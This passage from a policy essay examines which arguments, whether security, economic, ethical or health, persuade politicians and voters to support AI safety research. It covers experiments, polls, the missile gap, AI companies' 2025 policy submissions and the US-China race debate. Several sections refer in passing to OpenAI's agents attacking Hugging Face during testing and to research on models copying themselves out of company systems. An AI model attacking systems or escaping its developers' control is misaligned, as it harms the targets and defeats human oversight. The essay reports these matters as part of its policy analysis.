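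Britain, by contrast, promised UK AISI more money in October. Both governments had seen the same incidents, so the incidents alone can't explain why only Britain promised more. Timing explains part of the difference, because the British Chancellor had a Budget that autumn and a majority to pass it, while Congress was busy with elections and funded the government through stopgap laws. But the White House could still have asked for a larger CAISI budget, and it relied on the companies instead. The incidents may have changed CAISI's research, however. NIST has announced CAISI guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, which is when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

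China is a poor test case because its regulators had less reason to announce new rules. They already had binding rules on AI, and Chinese companies' agents had not carried out the attack.

American officials acted faster when the danger came from a rival. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that intelligence officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, of working for China. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and a week later it put Megaspeed and six other companies on its export blacklist. Four months after the Hugging Face attack, no comparable federal rule applied to American developers.

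The department already had legal powers over exports, though, and would have needed a new law to control the release of models at home. Rivalry with China had not always come first, either. Lau and colleagues report that by May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, after Nvidia had lobbied for months for approval.

Voters may press the next Congress to do more. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice in November. The same voters approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than AI agents that escape their tests.

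## Experiments on which arguments persuade

Campaigners for state funding of AI safety research often assume that security and economic competition move politicians more than ethics does. Experiments can test this by giving people different arguments at random and comparing their responses. The results show what the audience cares about, so they are only indirect evidence of officials' motives. But if ethical arguments work about as well as strategic ones, officials who keep talking about security must have some other reason, such as a mistaken belief about their audience or a real concern with security.

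### Emails to American state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested the assumption on politicians. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices an invitation to a webinar on AI policy. They randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email. Some versions told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control versions only described the think tank.

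The emails also differed in frame. Some presented AI as a matter of economic and geopolitical competition, and others stressed its ethical and social effects. Schiff and Schiff describe one story about growing competition between the United States and China, and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it.

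Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 5% of offices had responded to the control email, about 6.4% would have responded to expert information and 6.7% to a story.

Legislators engaged with the ethical frame as much as with the competitive one, whichever party they belonged to, but the experiment may have missed a small difference. If half the offices received each frame and 5% of each half responded, for example, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about one percentage point either way, or a fifth of the response rate. With that margin, the experiment could easily miss a 10% advantage for one frame, but it would probably detect one as large as the 34% gain from stories. The result is therefore decent evidence that the competitive frame was not far better at getting legislators' attention,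 but only weak evidence that the two frames were equally effective.

The frames also don't correspond neatly to motives, and neither was about health. The competition frame combined wealth with rivalry between states, so we can't tell which attracted interest. The ethical story was about an American whom American police had wronged, and a legislator who sympathises with him may care much less about people abroad or in the future.

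Attention to a message is also weak evidence that a legislator will vote for a policy or fund it. A legislator may open a message because she disagrees with it, or an assistant may open it and never mention it to her. State legislators can regulate how local police use facial recognition but can do little about rivalry with China, so the ethical frame may have had an advantage that it would lose in Congress. The experiment also took place about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few politicians had a settled position on AI. Its results are averages across thousands of offices, so an argument could interest most of a legislature and still fail to persuade the committee members who control spending.

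### What legislators say about AI

In December 2021 the same researchers invited the legislators to answer a survey, which they later analysed with the political scientist Robin Jacobson. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports that 129 offices in 44 states took part. Respondents had to choose between the view that AI's benefits for innovation were tremendous and its risks not too hard to address, and the view that its social and ethical risks were a major concern. Overall, 73% chose the second view, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans.

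Only about 2% of the offices responded. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators. This imbalance matters little for the question about risks, because the two parties answered so similarly that correcting for it leaves the total at about 73%. A more serious problem is that legislators who already worried about AI had more reason to complete the survey. The 73% amounts to roughly 94 people, or 1.3% of those invited, and the others may think quite differently.

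Support for public spending depended on its purpose. Republican and Democratic legislators gave similar support to funding AI research and development, but Republicans were about 31 percentage points less supportive of increasing the government's own capacity and expertise in AI. If that gap is real, grants to universities should be easier to pass with votes from both parties than a larger staff for an institute such as CAISI. But the House Science Committee's unanimous vote for CAISI in 2026 shows that such an institute can still win support from both parties. The survey question also covered AI research in general, so some legislators who supported funding may have wanted faster progress rather than safer systems.

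Legislators in the survey also said whom they would listen to. On average, both parties ranked academics and think tanks second out of seven groups on ethical and social issues, and third on security and competitiveness. Republicans gave private companies considerably more weight than Democrats did. Schiff and Schiff's emails came from a nonpartisan think tank, and the same ethical message might have done worse from a civil rights group.

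Legislators' actions on a real bill are better evidence of what persuades them than their answers to researchers. Jacobson and colleagues followed four state AI laws through committee hearings and floor votes. One was a 2019 Idaho bill on software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Its supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents denied it. The sponsor, a Republican, then put more emphasis on the complaint that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. Legislators dropped the requirement that the software be free of bias, kept public access to the data, and passed the bill unanimously.

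In Colorado, by contrast, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a bill on facial recognition won Republican support, including from some who had opposed the insurance bill. Its supporters raised racial discrimination as only one of several concerns, and six academics gave evidence for it. Ethical arguments can therefore have very different political prospects. Appeals to transparency and unknown risks could win support from both parties, while appeals to racial fairness tended to divide them. That may help explain why the American institute dropped research on bias but kept its work on biological misuse. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, though, so their cases can't show how often appeals to transparency failed.

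Local politicians seem less sure about security than about other effects of AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, in which most local policymakers expected AI to create significant risks for society. Support for regulation grew between the two surveys. Officials most often answered "don't know" to questions about international conflict (26%) and war between great powers (24%). An argument based on international rivalry may therefore be harder for a city councillor to judge than for a senator who receives intelligence briefings. Most of these officials also thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so they had little at stake in their answers.

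### Arguments tested on the public

Voters are much easier to recruit for experiments than politicians, and their opinions may influence legislators. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They showed some respondents a statement by an invented politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned that AI and automation would reduce jobs and worsen working conditions. In the optimistic version, the politician promised new jobs and higher productivity. A balanced version combined the two.

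Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These changes were modest and did not lead people to favour particular policies in any obvious way. For instance, all three statements slightly increased support for redistribution. Persuading people that the government should act may therefore not persuade them to support a particular policy.

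Battiston and colleagues also measured whether respondents acted. Almost 43% said they would sign a petition on AI and automation, but only about 3% signed one on the petition website. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign. This gap between what people said and did is a reason to take Schiff and Schiff's clicks more seriously than a poll, since clicking is at least an action.

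In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about human extinction distract people from harms already occurring. Across three experiments with 10,800 participants, headlines about catastrophe did not reduce concern about immediate harms. However, when *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested which messages could mobilise people, existential risk came last in every demographic group among its 1,063 participants, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential.

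Concern for children is the closest these studies come to a health-based motive. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports tests of messages on focus groups, whose participants were widely concerned about AI's effects on children's education and development. They did not believe many of the claims of miraculous health improvements in a script favouring rapid AI development. Health may therefore work better as a reason to restrain AI than to hurry it. Focus groups are too small to show how common such reactions are, but these are consistent with how quickly American states passed rules on chatbots and children.

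### Rivalry with China

If rivalry were the strongest argument, people who heard it should become more willing to spend on AI or less willing to restrain it. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes an early test on the American public. Everyone in the experiment read that analysts believed the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. Some then read a short article with an extra message. In one version, a national security official urged the country to invest heavily to stay ahead. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to catastrophic war. In a third, Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the good of all people.

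The official's and Hawking's messages did little to change people's views. Musk's warning reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, by 27% on GovAI's estimate. The official may have had little effect because everyone, including the control group, had already read about an arms race. Musk and Hawking differed in reputation as well as in what they said, so the experiment can't show whether the public rejected the appeal to humanity or simply paid more attention to Musk. It does show that a security argument can reduce support for an arms build-up, since fear of war is as much a security concern as fear of falling behind.

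Recent polls also give little sign that rivalry overrides concern about safety. According to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most American voters would choose stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Engagious reports that conservatives in the focus groups worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips. Some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Realists predict competition from that premise, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

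Polls can mislead about which framing persuades people when their questions also describe different policies. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely American voters, found that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. Testing the most capable models for national security got the least support. This doesn't show that security language lowers support by nearly twenty points, because the question that got 78% asked voters to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation at all. Changing the alternative can make a large difference. Support for banning a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards rather than one without AI rules.

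In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) avoided part of this problem with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally.

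People chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56% of the time and those that put innovation first roughly 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap was about four times as large as those for the other two features. It was smaller in India, and in China it was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

The researchers repeated the choices for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The preference for safety was about the same in all three, while the preference for international rules was stronger for war. So thinking about military AI did not push people towards national rules, though Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The average may not apply to governments, because respondents with high incomes, higher education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than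 others, and ministers and senior officials mostly fit that description.

### Support for rules and support for spending

None of these experiments measured support for spending on AI safety research. The closest questions were GovAI's on investing in military AI and one on tax credits for innovation in the survey by Battiston and colleagues. Support for the tax credits rose by 3.3 points among people who read the optimistic statement and 3.6 among those who read the balanced one. Hope may be a better argument than fear for subsidising technology, even though fear created more demand for intervention. Safety research could plausibly benefit from either, because it promises both to prevent harm and to make a useful technology more reliable.

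Support for regulation is a poor measure of support for spending, because regulation costs the government little. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to give up some innovation for safety, but not any public money.

A better experiment would ask legislators on spending committees to divide a fixed sum between AI safety research and other programmes after reading a security, economic, ethical or health argument. The researchers could then tell some of them that foreign rivals would also have access to the results. A legislator thinking mainly about national advantage should then cut the safety budget, while one thinking about human welfare should keep it the same or increase it.

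### Climate change and foreign aid

Researchers have tested similar frames on climate change for longer. In *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change* (2012), Teresa Myers and colleagues gave 1,127 Americans news articles that presented climate change as a danger to the environment, public health or national security. The health article was the most likely to produce emotions consistent with support for action, such as hope. The security article may have backfired by angering people who already doubted or dismissed climate change.

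This counts against the idea that security arguments win over sceptics, but Myers and colleagues measured feelings, not willingness to pay. In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath found that arguments about health or economic benefits raised support for climate policy itself no more than the usual argument about avoiding climate damage. By then most Americans had been hearing about climate change for decades, and one new article was unlikely to change many minds. Opinions on AI are newer and may be easier to change, at least until the parties settle into opposing positions.

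Foreign aid is a closer parallel, because it involves spending that the public can see as either generous or strategic. In *The Effect of Geostrategic Competition on Public Attitudes to Aid*, Terence Wood, Christopher Hoy and Jonathan Pryke (2021) told some Australians about China's growing role as a donor in the Pacific. This made them less hostile to aid and more supportive of aid to the Pacific, as a realist would expect. But it also reduced support for using aid to advance Australia's own interests, which the researchers had not expected. A finance ministry that approved the same money because of China might care more than the public did about who benefited.

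## How security arguments are used and misused

Experiments have found little evidence that security arguments persuade better than ethical ones, but people in Washington seem to believe they do. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Because security arguments have that reputation, they will be used by people who simply want something from the government as well as by people who fear China.

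A security claim is sincere when the speaker makes the request because they fear the threat. Suppose an official asks for money to test AI models because she worries about engineered pathogens. A colleague might believe in the same danger but want the money mainly to protect patients abroad. His claim about bioterrorism is true, but he makes it because the finance committee cares about the threat. Whatever their reasons, either of them could be guilty of threat inflation if they went beyond the evidence, for instance by calling an attack certain when it is only known to be possible.

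Four questions help to tell these cases apart. The first is whether the evidence supports the threat. If it doesn't, the speaker is exaggerating, sincerely or not. The second is whether the proposed measure would reduce the threat, since people often use a real danger to justify a remedy that has little to do with it. The third is whether the speaker stands to gain. This is a reason to check the claim more carefully, but the claim may still be true, just as a company that sells locks may be right about the risk of burglary. The fourth is whether the speaker still wants the same policy when the threat recedes. If so, the speaker must have another reason for it, which may be better than the security one. Congress apparently had another reason when it expanded PEPFAR while the evidence that AIDS endangered armies was weakening.

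### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop projected 1,000 Soviet ICBMs against 70 American ones by 1961. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, took up the warning and campaigned on the "missile gap" in the 1960 presidential election.

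| Source | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Alsop's projection, 1958 | 1,000 |
| US National Intelligence Estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 launchers |
| US National Intelligence Estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Later historical accounts | As few as 4 |

By the autumn of 1961 the United States had dozens of ICBMs, as well as missiles on submarines, and the missile gap was in its favour.

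The early estimates were mostly of how many missiles Soviet factories could produce if the country's leaders wanted as many as possible. The leaders had decided to wait for a better missile, while Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country was turning them out like sausages. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Until satellites covered the rest, a careful person could sincerely believe in the missile gap, but the evidence did not support figures as precise as Alsop's.

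Estimates also tended to match the interests of the people making them. Air Force analysts gave the highest numbers and Army and Navy analysts the lowest, although they all had access to much the same intelligence. The Air Force would operate the new ICBMs, and the other services competed with it for money. The evidence was poor enough that each service could honestly believe the number that suited it.

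The United States kept building missiles after the gap had disappeared, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The build-up would have been a sensible response to a real gap, but Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, said in 1967 that the country would have built a smaller arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Planners had wanted to guard against a possible later Soviet build-up. It did come, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. The American expansion was probably one of the causes, so exaggerating the Soviet threat may have contributed to the Soviet build-up.

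### What AI companies asked for in 2025

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and cited competition with China to support all five of its main proposals. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) described a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy. Anthropic (2025) wanted the government to treat powerful AI as a "critical national asset". But Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that the companies disagreed about regulation and how to thwart China.

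| Request | Would it reduce the threat from China? | What the company would gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: relief from state AI laws | Only if those laws would seriously slow American research | Fewer rules and less legal liability |
| OpenAI: freedom to train on copyrighted work | Perhaps a little, since companies could also buy licences | A defence against lawsuits |
| Google: lighter rules on chip exports | Unclear, since more chips might reach China | More cloud business abroad |
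| Anthropic: stricter rules on chip exports | Probably, by slowing Chinese developers | Weaker foreign competitors |
| Anthropic: government testing of models | Yes, if officials act on the results | Rivals would face tests that Anthropic already runs |

OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily share information with the government in return for relief from the 781 state AI bills it counted. Most state bills never become law, and OpenAI didn't estimate how much those likely to pass would delay a frontier model, so we can't tell whether removing them would affect competition with China. There is a respectable argument for one national rule instead of fifty, but it doesn't depend on that competition.

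Its copyright argument is a clearer case of threat inflation. American courts allow some unlicensed use of copyrighted work as "fair use", and authors and newspapers were suing OpenAI over the material it had trained on. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". But American companies could still buy licences, though this would make training more expensive, perhaps a lot more. In the same document, OpenAI judged that DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that had alarmed Washington in January, was at best equal to several American models at reasoning.

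OpenAI also suggested a "national security waiver" from environmental review for new power plants and data centres. The waiver could speed up construction, which has some connection to the threat. It would also make it harder for people to object to a power plant near their homes.

The industry had used the same threat against other rules. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting technology such as facial recognition would put America behind China. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, said the bill would let China take the lead. Transformer also cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. (AGI, or artificial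 general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.) One official decided it was a sales pitch. The industry has cited this threat in support of so many different requests over eight years that it is probably not the reason for most of them.

Google also wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and thought policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. It objected to a Biden-era rule limiting chip exports because it burdened American cloud companies. A company that mainly feared China would have been more willing to accept that burden. In Google's defence, it asked for more resources for the bureau that enforces export controls, and a badly designed rule can drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers.

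Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and said that developers like itself "should be required" to test their models if evidence showed critical risks to national security. Asking to be bound by a requirement is better evidence of sincerity than asking to be freed from one. Anthropic also described the threat fairly carefully. It reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about making biological weapons, but added that the model did not have abilities that endangered national security. Still, strict export controls would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and do Anthropic little harm, since it buys chips and doesn't sell them. Nvidia, a chip seller, called the controls "misguided".

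Supporters of export controls also disagreed about what the controls had achieved. Anthropic wrote that they had effectively prevented significant advances by rival states. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, wrote in its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) that earlier controls had been too weak and that Chinese models were now only about six months behind. Both wanted stricter controls. IAPS could be right that the first version had loopholes, but if supporters cite both success and failure as reasons for a policy, they should explain what evidence would count against it.

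### Safety research as a national advantage

Advocates of AI safety research have used strategic arguments too. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) argues that the federal government has an opportunity to "secure America's technological lead" by funding research on reliability and security. The memo proposed a fellowship programme costing about $40 million a year, four times CAISI's budget, and suggested that agencies could move 5–10% of their existing AI research money to the subject. Kraprayoon wrote it on an "AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship" fellowship, but its title refers to "assurance and security" rather than safety.

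According to the memo, only 32% of Americans trust AI, this distrust slows adoption, and more reliable systems would therefore help the economy and national competitiveness. Models do fail unpredictably, and research could reduce these failures. The claim that such research would help America keep its lead is weaker, because Chinese developers can also use any published results.

Kraprayoon also gives a better argument for public funding, which would hold even if China stopped developing AI. Companies fix the faults that drive customers away but tend to neglect expensive basic research and the dangers that arise when many AI agents interact. The strategic argument therefore looks more like a reasonable claim chosen for its audience than like threat inflation.

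IAPS put similar research under the heading "Build trust in American AI". Its list covered the important topics in loss of control, including tests for deception and ways to prevent models from copying themselves out of a company's computers. IAPS would also accept the government restructuring or replacing the American AI Safety Institute, provided that some federal body kept doing the work. ARI (2025) likewise told the White House that America must stay at the forefront of AI while keeping powerful systems under human control.

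AI safety groups gain influence, and sometimes grants, when governments take AI risks seriously, so they deserve the same scrutiny as companies. The main danger for them in using security arguments is that officials will believe them, because a US government that funds safety research to stay ahead of China has a reason to keep the results secret and to drop the research when it slows American companies down.

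### "Under the guise of national security"

In a US Department of Commerce statement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick accused earlier officials of using security as a pretext for regulation. He gave no example of a regulation that lacked a real security purpose, and the institute he was reforming had never had the power to regulate. His charge could still be true of some policies, such as President Biden's use of a defence law to make AI developers report to the government.

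In consecutive sentences, Lutnick said that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators and that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory", and FedScoop expected the centre's main role to stay much the same. Lutnick kept the security tests, which he would probably have ended if he had believed that security was only a cover for regulation.

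He may have meant that voluntary tests for cyberattacks and chemical weapons were legitimate but rules on subjects such as bias were not, which would make his position consistent. But his plans for CAISI to fight foreign regulation and dominate technical standards would help American companies sell their products, whether or not they made anyone safer.

### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, has argued that the strong version of the argument about a threat from China is wrong. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke write that China does not appear to be racing to build AGI. They say its leaders have not made AGI a national priority, most influential policy advisers doubt it is imminent, and the government is mainly trying to spread AI through the economy. They say the actual race is between American companies.

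Transformer, drawing partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's research, adds that the Chinese government's plan for adopting AI across industries does not mention AGI and that officials have not concentrated the country's computing power in one project. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. China's five-year plan of March 2026 does cautiously mention exploring ways to develop general AI.

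*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage saying that many of the people promoting this story stand to gain from investments or looser rules. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay on the threat to the free world in 2024, then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

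This is good evidence against claims that China has a secret crash programme, but weaker evidence that nobody should worry. A secret programme would not appear in a published plan, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have said they want to build AGI. China may also be spending less because American export controls have left it short of chips, in which case it might join the race if it could. And a country can use AI for espionage or war without building AGI. The missile gap is a useful comparison because analysts mistook what the Soviet Union could build for what it had decided to build. With AI, outsiders can at least test many Chinese models directly, and these have turned out to be quite close to American ones.

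Supporters of stricter AI policy also helped spread the race story. Transformer describes how research groups funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, influenced the Biden administration's efforts to slow China down. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.) Under Trump, others cited the race as a reason to remove rules. The story's popularity therefore can't be due only to one industry's interest in deregulation.

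Ó hÉigeartaigh's greatest worry is that talk of an AI race will cause one. If Chinese leaders come to believe that America is racing for dominance, they may decide they have to race too. In 2018 he and Stephen Cave distinguished the dangers of an AI race from the dangers of talking about one. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) used their work to argue that either a race or talk of one could make precautions and cooperation less likely.

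### Would weaker rules make a country safer?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts that AI raises real security problems but rejects the three assumptions on which the case for removing safety rules in response depends: that going faster produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows innovation significantly, and that the lead is worth more to national security than the safety a country gives up.

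Against the first assumption, Abiri observes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that gave up its safety rules might therefore gain only a few months' lead. Supporters of speed could reply that a narrow lead is why America can't risk delay. Which side is right depends on what a country could do with those months. A short lead would be enormously valuable if the first to build AGI could use it to dominate everyone else permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning would allow such domination, and think racing would increase the risk of catastrophe and make safety research less likely to succeed.

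The evidence on how regulation affects innovation comes largely from environmental rules. A review cited by Abiri found that these generally had small effects on competitiveness. Abiri goes further and credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD, but both companies also received a lot of government support, and carmakers may not be a good guide to frontier AI. It seems safer to conclude that well-designed rules may do little harm to innovation than that they do none.

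Abiri's third and most important objection is that, without safety rules, a country's own companies might release models that help criminals attack its computers or terrorists make biological weapons, and might eventually build systems that nobody can control. The country would face these dangers even if it were ahead of its rivals. Rules on domestic companies can therefore be in its interest even if China doesn't copy them, though they would do little about dangers from Chinese models.

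Some of Abiri's own claims are inflated. Abiri writes that deregulation "puts bioweapon capabilities in everyone's hands" and "guarantees" that countries will deploy AGI they can't control. The evidence supports the weaker claim that it raises the risk of both, which is enough for the argument.

### Have security claims weakened safety standards?

Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West make a related argument about military AI. They start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later developed methods for deciding how safe nuclear power should be. Starr thought experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, which is similar to the risks of everyday life. His design target was one death a year for every 100 million.

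Khlaaf and West argue that competition with China is no excuse for abandoning such safety standards, since engineers were able to work to them during a nuclear arms race. They accuse AI companies and safety organisations of deciding for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and of using terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" more loosely than safety engineers do.

Khlaaf and West's argument about competition is persuasive. Competition with China doesn't make a targeting system any better at telling a school from a barracks, and an unreliable system endangers the army using it. Testing military AI against established defence standards, as they propose, would reduce that danger directly.

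Khlaaf and West are less convincing on "speculative" risks. They blame warnings of an arms race and warnings of human extinction for the same decline in standards, but people who fear extinction usually want stricter tests and slower deployment. Starr's method also works best when engineers can estimate how often a system will fail. Nobody has a record of failures from which to calculate the chance that a future model will escape human control, and leaving the risk out would amount to treating it as zero. Khlaaf and West also wrote before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, after which it became harder to call every warning about loss of control speculative.

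### When selfish measures protect other people

Some security threats are real, and a government that addresses them only to protect its own citizens can also protect people elsewhere. Companies that manufacture DNA, for example, can check each order against the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and verify who is buying. A state might require these checks to prevent an attack at home, but they also make people elsewhere safer because pathogens can cross borders. The state also has a selfish reason to want other countries, including rivals, to adopt the same checks, since a terrorist whom one company refuses could order from a less careful one abroad.

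Security strong enough to protect a model's weights from foreign states would also protect them from terrorists. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it to ignore its safeguards. IAPS wanted NIST to set security standards strict enough to resist attacks by foreign states.

In these cases, selfish measures also help others because the state benefits from preventing the harm, not from leaving its rival exposed to it. This no longer holds when a government would rather keep an advantage to itself. For example, its testers might find a flaw in software that most countries use. Telling the software's makers would let everyone fix it, but keeping it secret so that spies can use it against China would leave hospitals at home and abroad vulnerable to anyone else who finds it.

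Protecting model weights from theft can also increase the risks from AI. A government that believes nobody can steal its companies' models may let those companies build more dangerous ones, even though secure storage doesn't stop a model from malfunctioning. A rival that can't steal or inspect the models may assume they pose a serious threat and hurry to build its own.

Distrust can prevent cooperation even when both sides would benefit from it. In the role-playing exercises described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), governments tended to focus on competing with China and companies on developing AI rapidly, and cooperation proved difficult. Such games mostly show what the players find plausible, but Transformer reported a real example. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the American Action Plan, which opens by declaring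 a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

### Effects on the research itself

Funders who think of AI safety as national security are likely to want more of the work done in secret. Anthropic asked for classified computing facilities for government tests and faster security clearances for industry staff. There are good reasons for secrecy. Testers may need real weapons data to judge whether a model's instructions would work, and a published account of a dangerous answer could help someone reproduce it. But scientists outside the government can't check a secret test or learn from its mistakes. American clearances are also generally open only to citizens, which excludes many foreign researchers in the field.

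Researchers may drop topics before any official tells them to. British and American officials dropped bias as a topic when they renamed their institutes, but the five research priorities that IAPS recommended to the White House had already left out discrimination and harm to children. IAPS may have considered other problems more urgent or more neglected. Still, anyone applying for money from a security programme has a reason to leave out subjects that its managers won't recognise as security.

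Working with Chinese scientists has also become harder. The Wire China reports that governments left Chinese institutions out of the international network of AI safety institutes, and that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. The academy had helped organise the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety a year earlier. The listing still allows American scientists to talk to colleagues there, but a cautious university may advise against it. Politicians also risk criticism. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.
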